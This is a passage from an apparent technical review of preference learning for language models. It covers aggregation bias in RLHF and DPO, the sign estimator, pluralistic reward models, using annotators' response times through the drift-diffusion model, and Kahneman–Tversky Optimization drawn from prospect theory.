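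Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, so no method does better in the worst case. RLHF and DPO do worse. Their distortion is at least about β when β is large and nothing limits drift from the starting model, and it can grow exponentially in β when drift is limited. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most people love answer c, like a slightly and get nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves only b. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the minority's votes can make b win slightly more often than a, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the starting model also almost never produces c, and the drift limit keeps it that way, RLHF has to choose between a and b, and it picks b, which is useless to almost everyone.

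These populations were constructed to produce bad outcomes, so the results don't show that real ones are as bad. A method with the best worst-case guarantee can also still give a poor answer in a particular case. In the 70/30 example, the content wins 52% of comparisons, so without a drift penalty Nash learning always includes it, as RLHF does.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility results by assuming more about how people differ. They first give a more direct description of the standard method's bias than the Borda count. They represent each answer by a list of features and each person by their tastes θ for those features. If the feature differences between paired answers follow a bell curve, the standard fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of everyone's θ. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is their probability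 of picking the first answer in a pair. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.20 at 73%, and 0.02 at 98%.

People with strong preferences therefore get little weight. If one person's utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1 and another's are ten times as large, the second person gets about a fifth of the first person's weight, and so has only about twice the influence. Aouad and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the people who care most are ignored in the limit. By their own formula, influence levels off as utility gaps grow, and the second person's never quite reaches twice the first's.

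In an example from the paper's appendix, with the features relabelled here, half of the annotators value detail at +2 and small talk at −1. The other half value detail at 0 and small talk at +1. The average tastes are +1 for detail and 0 for small talk. But the standard fit gives small talk about 0.23 times the weight of detail, because the second group has milder tastes and so counts for more.

The sign estimator gets this case right because the two groups are mirror images around the average. Its central assumption is that for every departure from average tastes, the opposite departure is equally common. Mixed logit with bell-curve tastes, which economists often use, satisfies this. To see why the assumption is enough, let t be the first answer's average utility minus the second's, and let e be the amount by which one person's gap differs from t. With β = 1, the share of choices that go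 to the first answer is the average of σ(t + e). If t = 0, the share is one half, because each e is matched by an equally common −e and σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1. The share rises as t rises, so the first answer gets most of the choices exactly when its average utility is higher.

Under symmetry, then, a developer only needs to know which answer wins a majority. Aouad and colleagues replace the usual training penalty with one that counts wrong predictions, so a confident mistake adds no more to the penalty than a slight one. The usual penalty trains the reward model to match the choice frequency in every pair. A single reward function generally cannot do that in a mixed population, so the fit gives up accuracy on some pairs to gain it on others. Average utility predicts every majority correctly, so it minimises the new penalty.

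The method has drawbacks. A count of mistakes changes in jumps, so training algorithms can't optimise it directly, and in practice the penalty is a smooth curve that gets steeper during training. For tastes over features, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it can take eight times as much data. The estimator also recovers the direction of average tastes but not their scale. For general utilities, it recovers only the order of the answers, which is not enough for RLHF.

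Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a language model prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over another in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers used these probabilities to compute each twin's tastes and the true average. They then drew individual choices and tried to recover the average from them. The angle between the estimated and true average tastes fell from 63° with the standard fit to 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs in which the fitted reward and the true average ranked the answers differently fell from 12% to 8%. The twins didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between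 twins, both methods did worse and the gap between them widened. An error of 41° is still large, and 200 twins simulated by one language model may differ from each other less than 200 real people would.

The 70/30 example isn't symmetric. The majority sits 1.5 above the average of −0.5 and the minority sits 3.5 below it, with nobody equally far above. The content wins 52% of choices, so the sign estimator gives it a positive reward, the same mistake as the standard fit. Averages and majorities disagree in exactly the cases where many people have a little at stake and a few have a lot. Most such questions would have this lopsided shape, as the Pell Grant does.

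### Modelling groups and individuals

Other researchers try to learn the differences instead of averaging over them. The simplest way is to assume a few types of people, each with its own reward function, as *MiCRo* (2025) does. Economists call this a latent class model, which is mixed logit with a handful of possible tastes. More classes can fit the population better but leave less data for each. In Aouad and colleagues' test, a model with two classes did better than the standard fit and better than models with three or five, but none of these models matched the sign estimator.

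*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) brought mixed logit into DPO but let only the strength of preferences vary. Standard DPO has a fixed number that sets how sharply choices respond to a difference in reward. MixDPO draws this number from a distribution, which it estimates during training. On a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, overall performance rose by 11.2 points. But because the number is always positive, MixDPO can only represent people who prefer the same answer with different strength, which leaves out the 30% who want the content gone.

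Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each answer a range of possible utilities, and a wide range suggests disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which for the reward model. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Scoring this way favours answers that nobody strongly objects to, so it would probably leave out the content in the 70/30 example. It might also leave out the Pell Grant if enough people disliked reading about it.

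A developer who knows who is asking can give different people different answers. If the chatbot shows the content only to the 70% who like it, average utility is +0.7, higher than any policy that treats everyone the same could achieve. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one model that takes into account a person's group memberships, such as age or expertise. They prove that it meets Gölz and colleagues' bound for all the groups at once, even when the groups overlap. When a group's members share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

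They tested their method by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the group each method served worst, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning did worse than random choice on this measure. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at some of the ratings, and they call the study exploratory.

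Researchers can also model annotators individually. *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, in which the estimate for an annotator with few ratings stays close to the average and moves towards their own data as ratings accumulate. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons.

### Whether average utility is the right target

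Some decisions affect everyone at once, so personalisation can't settle them. A hospital network needs one rule for allocating donor hearts, and a company may want one policy on which requests its chatbot refuses. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model already combines their preferences, with moral assumptions built in. Most of the work above takes average utility as the goal.

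The best-known argument for that goal is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do society's. Suppose also that society treats people alike, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of people's utilities. Aouad and colleagues rely on this theorem but acknowledge that their utilities are for definite outcomes, not gambles. The logit model sets the scale of utilities by how often people err, and that scale need not match Harsanyi's.

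*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a more practical argument for averaging. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of anyone's utility, so a sound way of combining utilities should give the same result if 10 is added to all of one person's utilities. Weighted and unweighted averages meet this requirement, but maximising the utility of the worst-off person doesn't, since the added 10 can change who counts as worst off. The paper proves that only such averages meet it, and treats equal weights as the natural choice.

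But comparisons don't determine the scale either, because they can't separate it from β. In the 70/30 example, the minority's −4 came from assuming β = 1 for everybody. The minority might equally have a utility of −1 and a β of 4, meaning they dislike the content only as much as the others like it but choose more carefully. Average utility would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the standard reward model would be right to favour the content.

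An old objection to adding up utilities is that there may be no common unit for comparing one person's gains with another's losses. Without such a unit, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and no rule for combining people's rankings meets a short list of basic fairness and efficiency conditions. Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that average utility becomes defensible once utilities are comparable, and propose measuring the strength of preferences by how quickly people choose. However, their method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, which amounts to giving everyone the same β.

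In practice, researchers choose a unit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder by a list of weights on different criteria and rescales every list to length 1 before averaging, so that nobody gains influence by caring more. The average still depends on the rescaling rule. Suppose one person's weights on two criteria are (1, 0) and another's are (0.6, 0.8). Both lists have length 1, and their average makes the first criterion twice as important as the second. If the weights in each list were instead rescaled to add up to 1, the first criterion would be 2.5 times as important.

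Some people would reject average utility even with a perfect unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and on that view the standard fit has the advantage of capping each person's influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia, 2026) keeps total utility as the goal but limits how much a policy may harm any person or group. It illustrates the effects with people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In the 70/30 example, a strict enough limit would rule out showing the content to everyone, although somebody would again have to decide how bad a −4 is to set that limit.

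## Response times as a measure of how strongly people prefer

People usually choose faster when they value two options very differently than when they value them about equally. Software can record how long an annotator takes without extra questions, so several research groups have tried to use response times to measure the strength of preferences. Most use the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s to explain how people choose between two options.

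### The drift-diffusion model

The model describes a choice between answers A and B as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero and changes at an average rate v, the utility of A minus the utility of B, but random noise also moves it. The annotator picks A if the total reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first, and the response time is how long this takes. A more cautious annotator has a larger b and so waits for more evidence.

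If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A over B) = σ(2bv) and mean time = (b/v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. When v = 0, the mean time is b². The first formula is the logit model with β = 2b, so in this model more cautious annotators choose more reliably.

Suppose b = 1. Raising v from 1 to 3 only increases the probability of choosing A from 88% to 99.8%, but it cuts the mean response time from 0.76 to 0.33. Response times can therefore help show how strong a preference is even when choices barely change.

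Response times can also distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well. An annotator with v = 2 and b = 1 picks A 98% of the time, and so does one with v = 1 and b = 2. The first has a stronger preference and the second is more careful. But the second takes four times as long on average (1.93 versus 0.48).

### Dividing choices by times

If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv). Dividing this by the mean time gives v/b, which is proportional to the utility gap. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio in a system that has a fixed amount of time to find one person's favourite option by asking them to compare pairs. The system calculates the ratio for each pair, then estimates the person's tastes from the ratios by linear regression. It doesn't need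 to know b, because b scales all the utilities equally and so doesn't change which option is the favourite.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. With b = 1 and a utility gap of 1, one timed answer is as informative about the gap as about 1.8 untimed ones. With a gap of 3, it is as informative as about 34, and with no gap the time adds nothing.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant, then simulated that person's answers to the system's questions. The system misidentified participants' favourite options less often when it used response times as well as choices. Concentrating on close comparisons, where choices are most informative, did not help the choice-only version, partly because close comparisons take longer to answer. Because the simulated answers came from the diffusion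 model, the test could not show how well the method works when people's behaviour departs from that model.

The ratio needs repeated answers to the same pair, which alignment datasets rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt it to neural networks and to data where each pair appears once. They train one model to predict the mean time t for a pair and another to predict the reward gap r. The obvious approach is to adjust r until r × t matches the choices, but then any error in the predicted times would go straight into the rewards. They instead minimise the average of

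[z − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t]²,

where z is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, which can come from choices alone. As in Kallus's orthogonalised method, small errors in the preliminary estimates then have a much smaller effect on the result. For rewards that are linear in an answer's features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when training uses only choices, but only linearly when it also uses times. They report better results than choice-only training on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including a task with preferences between images.

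Response times may also help a model adapt to someone new. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, cannot always learn a new person's preferences from examples of their choices, even with unlimited examples. It can if it also receives response times averaged over many people with the same tastes. In simulations with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy on a new type of person from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it slightly on familiar types, from 92.5% to 90.5%. The paper also reports results using real response times from 42 people choosing between pairs of food lotteries. With 16 example choices, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for new people and from 67.5% to 71.0% for familiar ones. These choices were much simpler than comparing two chatbot answers.

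### Recovering the average in a mixed population

The ratio does not solve the problem of averaging people who want different things. If many people compare the same two answers, their average choice divided by their average time is positive whenever most choices favour the first answer. In the 70/30 example, people would on average be better off without the content, but the ratio for including it is still about +0.09. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone shares the same reward function.

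Echenique and colleagues drop that assumption. Like the logistic curve, tanh(bv) flattens for strong preferences, so average utility cannot be inferred from choices alone. But the minority in the 70/30 example would answer in about half the time the majority takes. To use such differences, the researchers multiply each choice by a weight w(t) that depends on its response time t before averaging over people.

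They choose the weight so that someone with utility gap v contributes v on average. In the diffusion model, a person's choice and response time are independent once v and b are fixed, so the average of choice times weight is tanh(bv) multiplied by the average weight. The average weight for that person must therefore be v/tanh(bv). Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth function achieves this for every v. For fast answers it is close to

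w(t) = b/t − 1/b,

and for slow answers it falls towards zero. With b = 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time counts as 3, one made in 0.5 counts as 1, and one made in 1 counts as 0.16. The average of these weighted choices estimates average utility without bias, whatever the distribution of preferences, even if each person makes a single anonymous choice. For answers described by features, the researchers treat each weighted choice as a noisy measurement of a utility gap and estimate average tastes by ordinary regression.

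The weights depend on b, which the researchers estimate from the fastest answers. Over a very short time the evidence is nearly all noise, so the rarity of very fast answers depends mainly on how far away the boundary is, and hardly on preferences. Let L(k) be the average of e^(−kt) over all response times. When k is large, only the fastest answers contribute much to it, and −log L(k)/√(2k) approaches b as k grows. To converge faster, the researchers use

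(log L(k) − log L(4k)) / √(2k),

in which the largest source of bias cancels. They still have to raise k slowly as the dataset grows, because few answers are fast enough to contribute. Their rule gives a k of only about 51 for a million answers, and they acknowledge that the estimate of b converges slowly.

If the model is right, this method removes the distortion that Gölz and colleagues found unavoidable with choices alone. Echenique and colleagues first checked it on simulated answers, using up to a million answers about a single pair of options and up to ten million about options with four features. The error of their estimate kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the standard logit fit levelled off. In one simulation, utility gaps were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with b = 1.25. The true average is 0.25, but the logit fit would settle at about 0.22 however much data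 it had. This error is fairly small but would be larger in a population with stronger or more lopsided preferences.

They then used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. They fitted a logit model to each person's choices and treated the average of the resulting tastes for money and for avoiding delay as the correct answer. They tried to recover this average from samples of anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times was about 3.6° from the average, while the standard fit was already close, at about 6.5°.

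The target itself relied on choices, which reveal only a person's tastes multiplied by their caution. If participants differed in caution, the more cautious ones had more weight in the target, so the test cannot show whether the method finds the right average.

### Ranking times within one annotator's answers

A less demanding approach assumes only that an annotator tends to answer faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) groups comparisons by annotator and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then uses the logit model for rankings to train the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. Each ranking ends with an imaginary comparison whose gap is zero, so the model also learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary reward-model training.

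On simulated data, this method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match ordinary training. When the answers came from a diffusion model and the simulated annotators differed in speed, the method raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. Ranking all annotators' times together lowered accuracy to 69.9%, because slow annotators then seemed to have weak preferences.

Standard alignment datasets do not include response times, but MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between language-model answers, includes the time annotators spent on each comparison. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by four of 227 annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one judgement per pair, grouping times by annotator and by the length of the answers. They also tried ranking comparisons by other measures of preference strength. The scores below are averages over 30 runs on RewardBench 2,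 a test of how well reward models identify better answers.

| Information added to the choices | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Strength reported by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than random rankings, and both did worse than using no ranking. Agreement among annotators did improve the score, so the method can work on these data, but the recorded times were a poor measure of preference strength. MultiPref's annotators also rated separate qualities of each answer and justified their choices, and the recorded time covered all of this. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying again with data from a simpler task, such as one that only asks for a choice.

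### What else affects response times

Even without extra questions, annotators may take minutes to read two long answers and seconds to choose between them. If b = 1 and someone decides in 0.5 units of time, adding a reading time of 0.5 cuts the weight of their choice from 1 to 0.16. Reading time also makes the estimate of b grow without limit as k increases. Echenique and colleagues can correct for this by using three values of k instead of two, but only if reading time is the same for every person and pair. Li and colleagues found that ignoring a constant delay made little difference to finding one person's favourite option, but reading time varies with the text.

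In MultiPref, the typical correlation between an annotator's response times and the length of the answers was 0.47. With agreement among annotators, it was only −0.08, or −0.05 after controlling for length. Echenique and colleagues suggest treating length as another feature that affects how fast evidence accumulates. However, an extra feature pushes the evidence towards one of the two answers, whereas long answers slow the decision whichever one the annotator prefers. Timing the decision separately from the reading would be better, but annotators may start forming a preference while they read.

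Inattention causes errors in both directions. An annotator who checks their phone appears to have a weak preference, and one who clicks without reading appears to have a very strong one. With b = 1, a click after 0.05 units of time counts 19 times as much as one after 0.5. If careless annotators click at random, their choices cancel out on average but add a lot of noise. If they tend to click the first answer and the order of answers is not random, they bias the result. Their clicks also distort the estimate of b, which relies on the fastest answers. Li and colleagues suggest eye-tracking to detect inattention, but this would make response times much less convenient to collect.

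Differences in caution are a more basic problem. Echenique and colleagues prove that if people have different boundaries, the first version of their estimate approaches the lowest boundary. Suppose the lowest is b = 1, and a more cautious person has b = 2 and a utility gap of 1. With weights calculated for b = 1, that person would contribute only about 0.14 to the average instead of 1. The method would then give cautious people almost no weight, much as the standard fit gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. Developers can estimate a separate boundary for each observable group, such as annotators using the same interface, but people within a group may still differ. Estimating each person's boundary would remove the method's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need many answers from each annotator.

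Even then, comparing utilities between people would depend on an assumption about noise. Multiplying someone's utility gap, boundary and noise by the same number changes neither their choices nor their response times, so researchers usually set everyone's noise to 1. If two annotators care equally but one's evidence is twice as noisy, the model estimates the noisier annotator's preferences as half as strong. Speed can also reflect how easy a judgement is. An annotator may see at once which of two sums is correct without caring much which one the chatbot gives.

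## Prospect theory as a training objective

RLHF trains a language model to maximise average reward, just as classical decision theory values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. People often break that rule when they choose between gambles. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned part of the theory into a training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, not comparisons between answers.

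### The theory

A gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 pays $60 on average. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) note in *Humanline* that most people would give it up for much less.

Prospect theory begins with a reference point, such as what a person has now. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from that point, and each further dollar matters less the further they are from it (diminishing sensitivity). The step from $0 to $100 feels bigger than the step from $1,000 to $1,100, and the same is true of losses. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles. For a typical person, the value of gaining or losing x dollars was

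v(gain of x) = x^0.88 and v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88.

A gain of $100 is then worth about 58, and a second $100 gain adds only about 48. A loss of $100 is worth about −129. The example gamble has a value of 0.8 × 58 − 0.2 × 129, or about 20, which is about the same as the value of a sure $30.

The last part of the theory is probability weighting. People act as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than they are, and likely ones less so. Tversky and Kahneman replaced a probability q with

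w(q) = q^c / (q^c + (1 − q)^c)^(1/c),

and estimated c at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The 80% chance of winning then counts as 61% and the 20% chance of losing as 26%, so the gamble is worth only about $2.

If a gamble has several possible gains, the formula applies to the chance of winning each amount or more. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, this person perceives the 80% chance of winning at least $50 correctly but treats the 20% chance of winning $100 as 30%. The $100 then gets a weight of 0.3, and the $50 gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

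### From money to log-ratios

KTO replaces dollars with a number r, computed for each answer:

r = log(p/p₀),

where p and p₀ are again the answer's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model. DPO builds its reward from the same log-ratio.

The reference point z is the average of r over all the answers the model might give, which is the same measure of drift that RLHF penalises. Sampling new answers to compute z would be slow, so the algorithm matches each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. It also treats z as a fixed number when updating the model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that training therefore doesn't strictly minimise the stated loss, which could in principle prevent convergence.

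Ethayarajh and colleagues found the 1992 value function numerically unstable in training, so they used the logistic curve σ, which also flattens in both directions away from the reference point. The value of an answer is

λ_good × σ(k(r − z)) if it was marked good, and λ_bad × σ(k(z − r)) if it was marked bad.

The number k, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the curve flattens. The paper calls it β and interprets it as risk aversion. The two weights replace the 2.25. The loss for each answer is its weight minus its value, and training minimises the average loss.

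Suppose both weights are 1, k = 0.1 and z = 5. A good answer with r = 15 has a loss of 1 − σ(1), or 0.27, while a bad answer with the same r has a loss of 0.73. Training therefore raises r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point makes these changes more precise, because if the model raised r indiscriminately across most of its answers, z would rise too and the loss would not improve.

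### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a wider family of training objectives, which they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the family if it can be written as an average of

a × v(reward − reference point) + constant,

where the reward is r times a scaling factor, the reference point is an average reward over some set of answers, a is a nonzero number for each example, and v is any function that never decreases.

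DPO qualifies if the rejected answer is the reference point. Its loss for a pair is −log σ(τ × r(chosen) − τ × r(rejected)), so v is log σ and a is −1. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, also qualifies.

The definition of a human-aware loss doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, so even a straight line would count as a value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they chose "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods and do not claim that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour. By one measure, DPO is closer to human loss aversion than KTO. On DPO's curve, falling 2 below the reference point lowers value about 2.5 times as much as rising 2 above it raises value, while KTO's curve is symmetric when its weights are equal. However, unlike the value curve in prospect theory, DPO's does not flatten for large losses.

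The researchers tested whether human-aware losses perform better than other methods by comparing two of them, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that are not human-aware losses. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The comparison cannot show that the reference point was responsible, because it covered only four methods and they differ in many other ways.

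### How well KTO works

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on the same human preference data using KTO and DPO. For KTO, they split each pair and treated the chosen answer as good and the rejected one as bad, which they acknowledge is naive because both answers may be good. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size when GPT-4 judged the answers. Its advantage was clearest in Llama models that had not first been trained on good answers written by people. KTO also beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and gave the remaining ones more weight.

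Human judges preferred KTO too. They compared answers from two versions of Mistral-7B with the dataset's reference answers, and chose the KTO model's answer over the reference 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time.

KTO's largest gain over DPO came on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it scored 53.5 against 40.0 after training a version of Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, KTO scored lower than DPO, with 31.2 against 36.5. The researchers also changed parts of KTO one at a time, and the table includes their results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

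| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with the reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers weighted twice as heavily | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers weighted twice as heavily | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The S-shape of the curve mattered most, and without it KTO lost nearly all of its advantage over DPO. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they adapted KTO to image generators in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*. The S-shape worked better than a curve that flattens only for gains or one that flattens only for losses.

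Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same code and data for every method. On GSM8K, KTO was level with DPO at 0.5 billion parameters, 2.1 points ahead at 1.5 billion and 0.9 ahead at 3 billion, but 3.6 behind at 7 billion. In a larger test at 1.5 billion, with five runs per method, KTO averaged 50.5 and DPO 49.8, and none of the 19 alternatives to DPO significantly outperformed DPO. These results may understate KTO's performance, because Li used the same learning rate for both methods and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times higher.

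The ranking also depends on the rest of the training process. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. When all the training used Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred the KTO model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 38% for DPO. When the initial training on example summaries also included news, DPO led 69% to 55%. A model trained on examples written by a larger model, with no preference method, reached 83%.

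KTO also does not always beat training on good examples alone. In *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B answered 69.3% of science questions correctly after KTO and 68.2% after the simpler method. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% after KTO, below the 36.1% it scored after the simpler method.

### How much of the theory remains

KTO keeps the reference point and a form of diminishing sensitivity, but drops probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that people never see the full range of answers a model might give, so they have no probabilities to distort.

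KTO has no loss aversion by default either, because both weights are 1. When the numbers of good and bad examples differ, the researchers recommend adjusting the weights so that good examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. This favours gains, the opposite of loss aversion. In their experiment, weighting bad examples twice as heavily as good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, lowered both scores in the table.

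The weights also do something different from the 2.25 in the original theory. Suppose annotators disagree about an answer and a share s of them mark it good. With z held fixed, KTO pushes the answer's probability up if

s × λ_good > (1 − s) × λ_bad.

With equal weights, an answer needs approval from more than half the annotators. If λ_bad were 2.25 times λ_good, the answer would need approval from more than 69%. The weights determine how many approvals it takes to outweigh one disapproval, whether or not any annotator feels losses more strongly than gains.

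Penalising bad answers more heavily may still be justified. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest it for preventing toxic output. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, changed the harmlessness reward in RLHF so that it fell twice as steeply below a threshold and had diminishing returns above it. Excluding ties, an AI judge found the resulting model less harmful than an ordinary RLHF model in 75% of comparisons, with almost no change in helpfulness. The curve comes from economic theory, but the researchers chose the factor of 2 because it gave the best results among several settings they tried. It therefore represents how cautious the developers want the model to be, rather than an estimate of how people feel about harm.

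KTO doesn't estimate a human value function, and its data would not be enough to do so. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) explains that loss aversion can be measured only from gambles that set a possible gain against a possible loss. An annotator who marks one answer good and another bad never makes that trade-off. Annotators also don't see r, so they cannot be averse to losses in it. The experiment with the largest improvement used UltraFeedback, whose ratings are synthetic and don't come from people. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

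In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues restore probability weighting. They argue that training should use answers in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be, and prove that the limits PPO places on probability changes are a special case of a sampling rule based on this idea. Their versions of DPO, KTO and similar methods apply such limits to each token and regularly replace the starting model in the log-ratio with a recent copy of the model being trained. On an instruction-following test, these changes let models trained on a fixed dataset match models trained on fresh answers. Without the changes, the models trained on fresh answers won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often.

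However, they assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes, because measuring the distortion for text is impractical with so many possible outputs. Most of the improvement came from updating the comparison model, not from the limits that represent probability weighting. The changes also helped with maths problems, where a computer checks the answers and human perception of probability doesn't affect the reward.

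### Ignoring extreme examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues also propose a simpler explanation for KTO's results. The logistic curve is nearly flat far from the reference point, so examples there have almost no effect on training. With k = 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 below the reference point affects the model about 3% as much as one at the reference point. If such an answer is labelled "good", the label may be wrong, and it has little effect on KTO training. In DPO, by contrast, a pair in which the model strongly favours the rejected answer has about twice as much effect as one in which it favours neither, so a mislabelled pair can do more damage.

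This would explain why KTO got worse with DPO's curve without assuming anything about human psychology. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because diminishing sensitivity to losses and ignoring hard examples are the same property of the curve. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that when KTO trains a simple classifier, it becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and differs mainly in its reference point and separate weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends KTO for a practical reason, which is that it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, especially when the labels are noisy or one kind is much more common.

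A model that ignores hard examples misses some that have correct labels and contain exactly what it needs to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise. Li's results support this only weakly. The training pairs came from models' own attempts at maths problems, so there were no human annotators to disagree about them, yet DPO led clearly only at the largest size.

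KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles disagreement between annotators. Suppose 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, DPO's best solution still favours B if the starting model made B more than about 58 times as probable as A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights and only two possible answers, each KTO update makes A more probable relative to B. This keeps a badly trained starting model from overriding the majority, but KTO would still favour including the content in the earlier 70/30 example. The researchers acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

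### Fitting the theory to people's choices

Roboticists have used prospect theory more directly, to predict what people will do. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares two models of a person choosing under risk. The first applies the logit model to average rewards, with β estimated from people's choices. The second begins by transforming the rewards and weighting the probabilities as prospect theory does, with both transformations also estimated from the choices.

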